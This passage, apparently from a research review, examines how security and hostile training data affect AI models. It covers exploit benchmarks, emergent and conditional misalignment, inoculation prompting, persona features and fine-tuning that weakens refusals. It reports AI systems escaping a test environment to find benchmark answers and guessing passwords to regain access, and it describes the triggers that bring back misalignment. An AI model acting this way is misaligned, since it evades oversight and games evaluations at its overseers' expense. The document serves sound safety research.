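The partial scores on this test measure the early steps of exploitation, because the task supplies the crashes. Anthropic nevertheless cites them as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. The two models differ by 2.8 percentage points on partial scores and by 36 points on full exploits. Of the attempts that made at least partial progress, 98% of Mythos 5's became full exploits, compared with 60% of Opus 5's and 13% of Opus 4.8's. Most of the difference is in the last steps, after the model has gained some control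 over the program.

This pattern fits ShayBenMoshe's view that programmers and attackers need different knowledge. Finding a memory error is similar to careful code review, which any good programming model practises constantly, but a model probably learns much less from ordinary code about getting around a program's defences. The results of Li and colleagues also suggest this.

Anthropic also distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them when it decides what customers may do. It lets every Opus 5 user search source code for flaws, which mostly helps people fix their own software. Only customers with an exemption may search compiled programs, a method attackers use more often. A training-data filter could try to make the same distinction, as ShayBenMoshe's revised proposal would require. The Claude results suggest that the two skills can be partly separated, but no one has yet separated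 them by filtering training data.

A model that is weaker at exploits isn't necessarily much less dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated networks, where the model starts inside a company's systems and has to reach a goal. In findings that Anthropic reproduces, the institute judged Opus 5, Mythos 5 and an earlier version called Mythos Preview to be similarly capable of attacking small, poorly defended networks. Opus 5 completed one simulated corporate attack in 8 of 10 attempts, while K3 had completed the same one in 1 of 10.

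The simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An attacker can get far into these networks by exploiting such weaknesses, without writing a new exploit for a well-defended browser. Many real organisations have the same weaknesses, so a developer who removed only the most advanced exploitation skills from a model would give them little protection.

### A matched pair and an unmatched one

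Opus 5 is far behind Mythos 5 on full exploits, while the filtered Kimi is only slightly behind the unfiltered one. These gaps are not directly comparable as measures of how much security training matters. Moonshot changed the security data and reports no other changes, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may differ in size, general training data and amount of reinforcement learning, any of which could produce a gap in exploitation.

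General ability alone probably doesn't explain the gap in exploitation between the two Claude models. Anthropic rates Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests, including tests of AI research, and ahead on some. If exploitation skill depended only on general ability, the two should be closer. Cyber training is a plausible explanation, but the comparison would support it only if Mythos 5 had received such training and the models were otherwise alike.

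The Kimi result has the opposite weakness. Moonshot isolated the right cause but measured its effect on a test that its unfiltered model had nearly mastered when given a hint and three attempts. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also looked almost identical until the task required a complete exploit. A harder test might reveal a larger gap between the two Kimi versions or confirm that removing the data did very little. Moonshot could find out by running both versions on ExploitBench.

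### Skill and willingness

All of these scores measure capability and provide little evidence of disposition, because the testers told the models to attack to find out what they could do. The little evidence on willingness comes from other observations, such as UK AISI / CAISI's finding that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. A model with the same disposition but slightly less skill would still try, and would fail a little more often.

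Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in Anthropic's automated behavioural tests, and it scored better than Mythos 5 on a range of alignment measures. Anthropic trained the model directly to follow a written set of values, which is a far more likely cause than the lack of deliberate cyber training. The card includes no results for a version that differs only in its cyber training, so the better scores can't be credited to leaving that training out.

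Some worrying behaviour needs hardly any hacking skill. Constantin notes that K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Anthropic describes how a service accidentally logged out an unfinished version of Opus 5, which then tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Removing every exploit from the model's training data would not have made it unable to guess passwords, and probably would not have made it less inclined to try.

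## Fine-tuning experiments that keep the code and change its stated purpose

Most of the experiments so far changed which security text a model learned from and then measured its skill. Betley, Tan and colleagues tested disposition instead, partly by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned chat models to write insecure code, and the models began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the team called emergent misalignment. When the team kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class, the malicious answers almost disappeared.

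The code was the same in both cases, so the difference in behaviour must come from the request. This is the most direct evidence that the stated purpose of a piece of code can affect a model's disposition separately from the code's technical content. Later work found that some of the bad behaviour was hidden instead of absent, which complicates the result.

### Three versions of the training data

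Each training example pairs a user's request with an assistant's answer. Betley and colleagues used three versions of the data, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up by mostly the same researchers:

- In the insecure version, the user asks for help with a Python program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw. The user didn't ask for the flaw, and the assistant doesn't mention it.
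- In the secure version, the user makes the same requests and the assistant supplies safe code.
- In the educational version, the assistant gives the same flawed answers as in the insecure version, but the user asks for insecure code and gives a legitimate reason. The wording varies from one request to the next.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the insecure and secure versions contain 6,000 examples each. The flaws in the insecure version are ordinary. In one example the paper reproduces, a line of code lets every user of a computer change a file.

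Betley and colleagues tested several models and found the effect strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model. The main test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would wish for, and another model grades the answers. In the version that Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) use in *Inoculation Prompting*, the fine-tuned model answers each question 100 times, and the grader scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The team discards answers scoring below 30 for coherence and counts the rest as misaligned if they score below 50 for alignment.

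| GPT-4o fine-tuned on | User's request | Code in the answer | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | – | 0% |
| Insecure version | Ordinary coding task | Flawed | About 20% |
| Secure version | Ordinary coding task | Safe | Near zero |
| Educational version | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose | Flawed | Near zero |

The number of unique examples also mattered. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that models trained on only 500 showed little misalignment.

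The 20% figure probably overstates how often the insecure model misbehaves. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

### Why the educational version matters

Comparing only the insecure and secure versions wouldn't show much about the effect of purpose. Insecure code is harmful, but it is also badly made, so a model trained on it might misbehave because the work is poor. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they fine-tuned models on answers people posted to chemistry questions online. The most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, and the most downvoted ones caused more, though presumably few of the people who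 wrote them meant any harm.

The answers in the educational and insecure versions have the same craftsmanship and operational detail, so neither factor can explain why only the model trained on the insecure version turns malicious.

It may seem odd that the request matters when training teaches the model to produce the answer. The reason is that the model predicts each token of the answer from everything before it, including the request. For a request *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, fine-tuning lowers the loss

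−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

The loss is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gives a flawed line of code a probability of 1% after an ordinary request and 50% after a request for flawed code. With natural logarithms, that line adds 4.6 to the loss in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The model would have to change much more in the first case to predict the same line well.

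But the educational version changes more than the purpose. The user also asks for the flaw and knows it is there, so the assistant is obedient and honest, whereas in the insecure version it deceives the person it is supposed to help. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the comparison between insecure and secure code on GPT-4o, the largest increase was 23.1 percentage points, on a test of deception, compared with 13.4 on their general test of alignment. The model may therefore be learning to deceive users, and the purpose of the code may matter less.

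A fourth version, in which the user openly asks for flawed code to hurt somebody, would help separate these explanations, because the assistant would be honest with the user while serving a harmful purpose. Without that version, the experiment shows that the request as a whole changes the model's disposition, but not which part of it does so.

The result still matters for filtering, because training on the insecure answers produces a different model from training on the educational ones. A filter that reads only the code must give both sets the same score, as it would for the proof of concept posted in three places.

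### How reliably the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on insecure code and on secure code, and did this twice with different random seeds. They then had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and compared the misalignment scores. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Three others showed this difference in only one run.

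The effect may not have a firm size threshold, because Tan and colleagues produced it in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two teams used different models and tests, and the choice of test seems to matter a lot. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the measured rate depends on the grader and its thresholds, and that graders may confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability. Models with the same rate on the eight questions can also misbehave in different ways.

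Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, they could avoid it by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Here, too, models could gain technical competence without the harmful disposition. But the team didn't use the educational version, so these results confirm only half of the original design.

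### The educational models still write insecure code

Although the educational models showed near-zero misalignment, Tan and colleagues found that they wrote insecure code on ordinary coding tasks about as often as models trained on the insecure version. The legitimate request kept the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, but the models still learned to write insecure code without being asked. A developer who adds a harmless reason to each training request would therefore still get a poor programming assistant.

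Tan and colleagues explain the educational result as a case of inoculation prompting, a method they introduced in the same paper. They add a short instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove it when they test the model. In one demonstration, they trained a model on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. The instruction already prompted the model to use Spanish during training, so the training did less to make Spanish its default.

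In fine-tuning on insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced broad misalignment to nearly nothing. The instruction's meaning mattered, since one that described subtle errors in the code also worked, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors failed. The educational requests would work the same way, except that each request explains the flaw in its own words.

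The same method reduced the mild misalignment caused by training on a dataset of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malice in the data anyway. If so, a model's disposition depends on the purpose it infers from the text, which may differ from the purpose a person or filter would assign.

Tan and colleagues then tested the educational models with the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" placed before the user's message. The models gave misaligned answers to the general questions a small fraction of the time. The original model gave none with the same prompt, so the misbehaviour came from the fine-tuning, not the prompt.

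### Contexts that bring the misbehaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues studied this problem more widely and called it conditional misalignment, in which a model behaves well on standard questions but badly when something in the prompt resembles its training data. There was a hint of this in the original study, where prompts that resembled coding tasks raised the insecure model's rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%.

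The team tested three ways of preventing emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. For the first two, the good examples were helpful and harmless chat answers, and the cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a piece of Python text. The educational data belongs to the third group, where the cue was a user's claim to be preparing material for a class.

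| Training | Model | Standard questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Educational version | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Educational version | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.3% |

Mixing was the least effective of these. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, a developer who used only the standard test would have seen almost nothing wrong with GPT-4o. The cue doesn't have to involve code. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. It showed no misalignment on the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the team asked what to do if bored on a fishing trip.

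Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. It reduced the rate to 0.41%, and most of what remained came from two of the eight questions.

The educational result depends heavily on the model. GPT-4.1's rate of 7.1% is an average over seven training runs, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same cue. The effect was barely visible in GPT-4o, the model for which the original team reported its main result. The original control therefore holds up fairly well for GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that a legitimate request will protect every model.

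In this case, the cue that made GPT-4.1 behave worse was a message stating that the request was for legitimate purposes and that the answer would contain no intentional errors. The training had apparently linked a teacher's request to bad conduct. A real teacher could then receive worse answers than other users, even if the label that caused the problem was accurate.

Inoculation prompts have the same weakness. After training with the "malicious, evil" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was to be honest or to seek the truth. The triggers were also hard to predict. In one experiment, the training instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and a test prompt *never* to adopt one could still bring back the unwanted character.

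Conditional misalignment was less common when the model being trained had written the training answers itself. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they repeated the prompt in the test, 21.6% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning. These results may help explain why Anthropic reported that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75–90% in its own reinforcement learning, where the model reasons before giving its own answers. However, Anthropic tested the resulting models without the inoculation prompt, so its figure may miss some conditional misalignment.

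### Does the model take on a character?

One of the two main explanations researchers have proposed for emergent misalignment is that the model infers what kind of character would write the training answers and then acts like that character. An assistant who secretly plants flaws in a user's program is probably malicious, and a malicious character would also give bad advice about money or health. A teaching assistant who supplies flawed code on request needs no bad motive. Betley and colleagues explained the success of their educational control in much the same way.

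The main evidence comes from OpenAI. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. The researchers used 44 test questions to compare the activity of about 2.1 million components before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They selected 1,000 that had become more active, then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

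Ten components controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, so it helps cause the bad behaviour. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that the team had rewarded for bad answers.

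Wang and colleagues think the model learns such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then strengthens a bad one because it makes the flawed answers easier to predict. Strengthening the character also brings out its other habits. The component became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training code was flawed, although the model still passed the misalignment test. This fits the later finding that standard questions can miss a change in disposition.

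### Or does fine-tuning erode earlier training?

The other explanation is that the model learns nothing new about being malicious. A pretrained model can continue all sorts of text, including threats and abuse, and developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on insecure code may weaken that later training. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues for this view based on a replication of the GPT-4o experiment.

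*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compares three versions of the same Qwen coding model: the pretrained model, the assistant trained from it, and that assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. Giordani measured how likely each was to produce a harmful answer about wanting to kill people. The assistant gave the answer a low probability, while the pretrained model and the model fine-tuned on insecure code both gave it a higher one, and their probabilities varied from word to word in very similar ways.

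Giordani also compared how training on the insecure and educational examples would change the model. He calculated each example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. Gradients from the same dataset tended to be similar, while those from different datasets were often unrelated or opposed, even though the answers were identical and only the requests had changed.

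The two groups of gradients may appear opposed only because Giordani subtracted a mean from them before comparing them. If it was the mean of both datasets together, the averages of the two groups would point in opposite directions afterwards, however similar they were before. The comparison would still show that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request, but not that one undoes the other. A model that inferred different characters from the requests would also produce different gradients, so the finding doesn't favour erosion over that explanation.

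The remaining evidence on erosion is mixed:

- Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it, as erosion would predict. They caution that these models may simply be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.
- In the same study, two pretrained models with no assistant training became misaligned in one of their two runs. They had little or no earlier alignment training to lose.
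- Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But OpenAI had still trained it to be a helpful assistant, so it had something to lose.
- Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned and pretrained models question by question. The average correlation between their harmlessness scores was about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation.

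If fine-tuned models simply returned to their pretrained state, the last correlation should be much stronger. Erosion alone also doesn't explain why the controls, training on secure code or educational requests, alter the model without causing the same damage. Erosion may contribute, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

The character explanation also has difficulties. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 prompts from real users. Misalignment was greatest on prompts that the original model represented internally as similar to the training data. The average correlation between misalignment and distance from the training data in that representation was −0.73, but averaging prompts in groups and reporting the best layer of each model both make the relationship look stronger.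 They found no such pattern when they instead told a model to play an evil character.

They also looked for the internal direction that separates misaligned from aligned behaviour. The direction in models trained on bad medical advice was similar to the one in models trained on bad financial advice, but almost unrelated to the one in models trained on insecure code. Misaligned models are therefore unlikely to all share a single evil character. The results fit better with several characters, each of which appears in contexts like those in training. Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results in a similar way.

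### Flawed code is different from an exploit

The insecure answers are ordinary programs with a weakness that an attacker could use. Such a program harms the person who asked for it, whereas an exploit usually does what its user wants and harms a third party. A model trained on exploits might learn to help attackers without learning to deceive its own users, so its disposition could change differently or hardly at all.

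The experiments also never test skilled work with a harmful purpose, such as well-written ransomware, because the bad examples in these datasets are all poorly done in some respect. The educational control shows the effect of giving a legitimate reason for bad code, but not whether a legitimate reason would have the same effect for a good exploit.

No published study seems to have repeated the design with exploits or penetration-testing transcripts, for example by presenting the same session once as an authorised test and once as a break-in. Fine-tuning on real attack material, such as the CyberLLMInstruct dataset, is a different experiment because it doesn't keep the answers the same while changing their stated purpose. The nearest alternative is bad security advice, which Chua and colleagues found in 2025 caused stronger misalignment than insecure code, according to Schreiber and Goldstein.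 But like insecure code, bad advice is poor work that misleads the user.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) keeps harmful answers the same and changes how they are presented, for instance as a retrieved document or as something the assistant said earlier. This resembles the educational design, but the answers appear only in the prompt, and the model's parameters don't change. The experiment shows how a model uses material in its prompt, which may differ from what it would learn from being trained on it.

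The results may not carry over to pretraining either. In fine-tuning, every flawed answer is in the assistant's voice and directly follows a request. On the web, an exploit is one of billions of documents by many authors, and nothing in particular links its author to the assistant. Reddy and colleagues cite 2026 research by Vetter and colleagues suggesting that the instruction-and-answer format is important for turning characters learned in pretraining into misaligned behaviour. If so, an exploit in a web crawl would affect the model's disposition less than the same exploit in a fine-tuning set.

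Pretraining could still produce conditional effects, since it mixes any harmful text with much more harmless text, and mixing hid misalignment more effectively than the other methods in fine-tuning. But Dubiński and colleagues report the effect with as little as 5% insecure code, and exploit code likely makes up far less than that of a general web crawl.

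## Fine-tuning on security material and on hostile text

Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code the same and changed the request around it. Other teams have changed the material itself, fine-tuning models on descriptions of attacks or on abusive comments that contain no code. Models trained on attack descriptions do much worse on safety tests. But fine-tuning on harmless text also weakens a model's safeguards, so worse results alone don't show that the attack content was the cause.

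### A dataset of attack descriptions

*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) describes a dataset of 54,928 instructions and responses about cyber attacks. Malware accounts for 35% of it, phishing and other kinds of deception for 25%, and subjects such as password attacks and unpatched flaws for the rest. The team calls the material "pseudo-malicious" because it explains attacks step by step, sometimes in pseudo-code, without including working harmful code. Much of it therefore has a harmful purpose but less operational detail than a real exploit.

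The team fine-tuned seven open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and tested them against a list of common AI security risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. Every model became more vulnerable to every type of attack. Llama 3.1 8B's score for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the model's instructions, fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

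The models also seemed to learn a lot about security. The best scored 92.5% on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test. However, some scores before fine-tuning were implausibly low. Phi 3 Mini scored about 5%, far below chance. It probably often failed to answer in the expected format, so part of its gain may come from learning that format.

### What the safety scores measure

In a follow-up by the same team, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, fine-tuned four models on the same dataset and tested them with a different tool, garak. It sends fixed sets of difficult prompts and reports how often the model fails. Failure rates rose steeply in all seven categories tested. These are five of the results for Mistral 7B:

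| Category | What the prompts include | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Jailbreaks, and hidden or encoded instructions | 9.1% | 68.7% |
| Improper output handling | Malicious requests, profanity and slurs | 8.9% | 50.1% |
| Data and model poisoning | Attempts to draw out malware and toxic text | 12.4% | 71.8% |
| Embedding weaknesses | Questions about prime numbers and connected graphs | 21.1% | 64.5% |
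| Misinformation | False claims, and coding requests that tempt the model to invent software packages | 16.0% | 74.6% |

The category names don't accurately describe what the prompts test. Data poisoning normally means tampering with training data, but these prompts ask for malware and abuse. The failure rate tripled on the category with prime-number questions, though getting those wrong doesn't make a model dangerous. Fine-tuning may have damaged the models' general ability, which could account for some of the other failures too. ElZemity and colleagues report no test of general ability that would settle this.

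The word "safety" also covers several different changes in behaviour:

- **Weaker refusal:** the model answers plainly worded harmful requests that it would have declined before.
- **Easier manipulation:** an attacker needs less effort to get around the model's refusals, or can take control of it with instructions hidden in a document.
- **Broad misalignment:** the model gives malicious answers to harmless questions, as in emergent misalignment.

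A model can change in one of these ways without the others. An assistant that no longer refuses any request may still give kind and honest advice about a family quarrel. The garak prompts test refusal, manipulation and ordinary accuracy, but hardly test broad misalignment. Some researchers divide refusal further. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which proposes a defence for code models, lists one benchmark for compliance with harmful requests and two others for writing malicious code.

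### Safety results for security models

Few developers of specialised security models publish safety results, and those results don't isolate the effect of security text. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) covers a reasoning version of Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B. Without a system prompt, the model passed 54.25% of the tests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Its developers had given it no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction-tuning, so the low score may reflect that lack of training rather than an effect of the security text.

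The pass rate was 98.25% with a system prompt and a separate filter model that blocks unsafe inputs and outputs. A company can therefore deploy such a model fairly safely, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out.

Manipulation is a particular problem for security assistants because they have to read text that attackers wrote. In *SecureCAI* (2026), injected instructions succeeded against a base model 80.4% of the time on average, and 4.3% of the time after the model was trained to resist them. The base model's rate shows that a model can be easy to manipulate without security fine-tuning. Filtering suspicious inputs in the same study reduced performance on security analysis by an average of 15.0%, because the filter blocked legitimate material that looked like an attack, the same mistake that training-data filters make.

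### Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals too

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it answer nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets also weakened its refusals and those of Llama 2, though less. The researchers suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training to be helpful might conflict with refusing.

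In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general question-and-answer datasets of 14,624 examples each, with safety-related questions removed. They gave the models 440 unsafe instructions and counted how many the models carried out. Compliance rose substantially after fine-tuning in every case.

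They also repeated each training run with five random seeds, changing nothing else. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of the unsafe instructions after one run and 82% after another. Researchers who train each model only once could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the training data.

When Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with ones written by Llama itself, fine-tuning did much less damage. They conclude that the damage depends more on how new the text is to the model than on the mechanics of fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues similarly found less conditional misalignment when a model had written its own training answers.

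This makes it harder to design a fair control for the security experiments. Attack descriptions are probably further from what an assistant would normally write than general chat answers are. If training on unfamiliar text weakens refusals, attack descriptions could weaken them more than chat data does, even without being harmful. The control data would have to match the attack descriptions in both size and unfamiliarity to the model.

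### Does security content do extra damage?

Neither *CyberLLMInstruct* nor its follow-up includes a harmless control dataset of equal size. The nearest substitute is a version of the dataset that ElZemity and colleagues reworded with DeepSeek-R1, adding warnings, legal limits and defensive context. Mistral 7B trained on this version failed 6.3% of the prompt-injection tests, fewer than before any fine-tuning. Training on a large amount of text about attacks therefore doesn't necessarily weaken a model.

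However, the warnings are themselves a kind of safety training, so the comparison can't show what neutral text would have done. Failures in the category with the prime-number questions also fell to 7.3%, below the original model's 21.1%. Warnings about misuse shouldn't help with prime numbers, so the rewriting probably also changed the quality or format of the answers.

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) come closer to a proper control in *Accidental Vulnerability*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on six datasets, then used three automated attacks that search for wording to get a model to answer harmful requests.

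| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8% |
| General instructions | 52,002 | 20.4% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% |
| Law | 500 | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers (two datasets) | 4,948 and 4,994 | 42.5% and 61.7% |

Pandey and colleagues describe the models trained on legal and security text as more vulnerable, but the difference is tiny. Their percentages are consistent with a test of 80 requests under each of three attacks, or 240 in all. If so, the attacks succeeded 52 times against the security-trained model, 49 times against the one trained on general instructions and 45 times against the original. Training on security text also increased vulnerability no more than training on legal text did.

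The harmful datasets did far more damage than the general one despite being only about a tenth of its size, so the quantity of text can't explain the effect. Their examples show an assistant complying with requests for things like instructions on stealing a car. The one example shown from the security dataset is defensive, since it describes Android malware and recommends protective software. The results fit the idea that a text's purpose affects refusals more than its topic does.

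They can't settle whether the attack descriptions in *CyberLLMInstruct* are harmful in the same way. *CyberLLMInstruct* has about 115 times as many examples as this security dataset, and in the follow-up ElZemity and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high. Even defensive security text might weaken refusals noticeably under such heavy training. Their results are good evidence that fine-tuning on *CyberLLMInstruct* makes a model less safe, but without a control they are weak evidence about how much of the loss comes from the attack content.

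Pandey and colleagues also tested their models for toxicity, dishonesty, bias and similar traits, and found little change. Their models trained on harmful data were much easier to manipulate but showed little sign of broad misalignment, a difference they would have missed if they had tested for only one of the two.

### Hostile comments and careless code

Training a model on bad code can make it behave badly in other areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reverse could happen, with hostile language making a model's code worse, in *SoK*, a survey of AI coding tools that includes some new experiments.

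One experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on either 2,000 hostile or 2,000 benign comments from a public collection of online comments. None of the text was code. The hostile set had about 144,000 tokens and the benign set about 145,000, which gave the experiment a harmless control of nearly equal size that the security studies lack. The fine-tuned models then wrote short Python programs, which two automatic checkers scanned for vulnerabilities. Training on benign comments raised the rate of reported vulnerabilities by 16%, and training on hostile comments raised it by 34%.

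The percentages are relative increases, and the checkers don't look for the same things. Bandit looks for security flaws, while Pylint looks for coding errors and bad practice in general. Wu and colleagues turned off some Pylint warnings unrelated to security, but the rest probably still include many harmless mistakes. The Llama results show how much this matters:

| Llama fine-tuned on | Bandit | Pylint | Combined rate | Programs correct on one try |
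|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.19% | 13.22% | 14.41% | 48.5% |
| Benign comments, one pass | 1.20% | 13.71% | 14.91% | 43.8% |
| Hostile comments, one pass | 0.95% | 17.49% | 18.44% | 41.6% |
| Benign comments, eight passes | 2.68% | 12.84% | 15.52% | 46.1% |
| Hostile comments, eight passes | 2.74% | 17.58% | 20.32% | 53.4% |

Nearly all of the gap between training on hostile comments and training on benign ones comes from problems Pylint found. Bandit, the security checker, found slightly fewer problems in the model's code after one pass through the hostile comments than in the original model's code. Training on hostile comments seems to have made Llama's code more careless, but there is little sign that it made the code easier to attack.

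The finding that the code still worked also needs qualifying. Llama wrote more correct programs after eight passes through the hostile comments than before fine-tuning, but it wrote fewer after one pass, whichever comments it had learned from. Before fine-tuning, Qwen was correct only 15.9% of the time, a third of Llama's score. Qwen is a larger model built for programming, so the test may have failed to collect or run many of its programs properly.

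The difference between hostile and benign comments was statistically significant in both Llama comparisons but in only one of the four Qwen comparisons. Each comparison used five test runs of each model, so the results account for chance in how a model writes code, but not for the variation between training runs that Fraser and colleagues found.

If the effect holds up, a model can link craftsmanship and hostility even when they are separate in the documents it was trained on. One possible reason is the "toxic persona" that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. A model that learns to imitate an angry commenter may also pick up other habits it associates with such people, including careless work. Alternatively, the hostile comments may have been worse written than the benign ones, and the model could have learned carelessness directly from them. Wu and colleagues matched the two sets for length,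 but not for spelling or reasoning. Training one model on polite but sloppy comments and another on eloquent abuse would help distinguish these explanations.

Wu and colleagues call the result misalignment, by which they mean insecure code. They didn't test whether the models refused less or gave malicious advice, so the result is not evidence of broad misalignment in the usual sense.

In a separate experiment, six unmodified models each received a prompt containing either a vulnerable function or its patched version, then wrote a new function in the same style. The new code was flawed 48.7% of the time after the vulnerable version and 45.4% after the patched one, and the difference wasn't significant for any model. One vulnerable example in a prompt seems to do little harm, but fine-tuning on thousands of comments that contain no code may affect how a model programs. A developer who checks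 only the code in a fine-tuning set could therefore miss text that makes the model's programs worse.

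## Keeping harmful material but marking or reframing it

Several teams have tested keeping hostile and dangerous text in the training data while also teaching the model that it is harmful. A developer might want to remove such text altogether, because hostile comments can make a model's code more careless, but these teams argue that a model with no experience of harmful text will struggle to recognise a harmful request. Longpre and colleagues found that their toxicity filters made models worse at detecting abuse, which is consistent with this argument.

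### Rewriting and tagging web pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on text they had first scored for safety. GPT-4o-mini graded a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and a small classifier learned to predict those grades. Qwen 2.5-7B then graded pages using the same written instructions. Each page got the higher of the two scores, because the team would rather overestimate danger than miss it.

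The scale measures several properties at once. A page can score 4 for strong profanity or detailed references to illegal activities, and 5 for instructions in harmful actions. A rude comment could therefore score the same as a calm account of a break-in, and a defender's exploit walkthrough could score as high as a criminal's. Some of the models the team tried as graders also made odd mistakes. One gave a page of Christmas worksheets for children a 3, citing "illegal activity".

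The team used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite pages scoring 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters or conversations between parent and child, keeping the facts and explaining why they are sensitive. The model turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant declines harmful requests, including ones about malware and hacking. The team then turned those conversations into short articles about ethics.

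In one version, the team also inserted a special warning tag at 5% of positions in unsafe text. The model learns to predict the tag near harmful content. As the model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

Rewriting probably works better for historical material than for exploits. In the team's main example, a page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The rewriting instructions require every sentence to be safe even out of context, and working attack code can't meet that requirement. A rewritten exploit would presumably keep the explanation of the flaw and drop the code, which is roughly the edit that ShayBenMoshe's revised proposal calls for.

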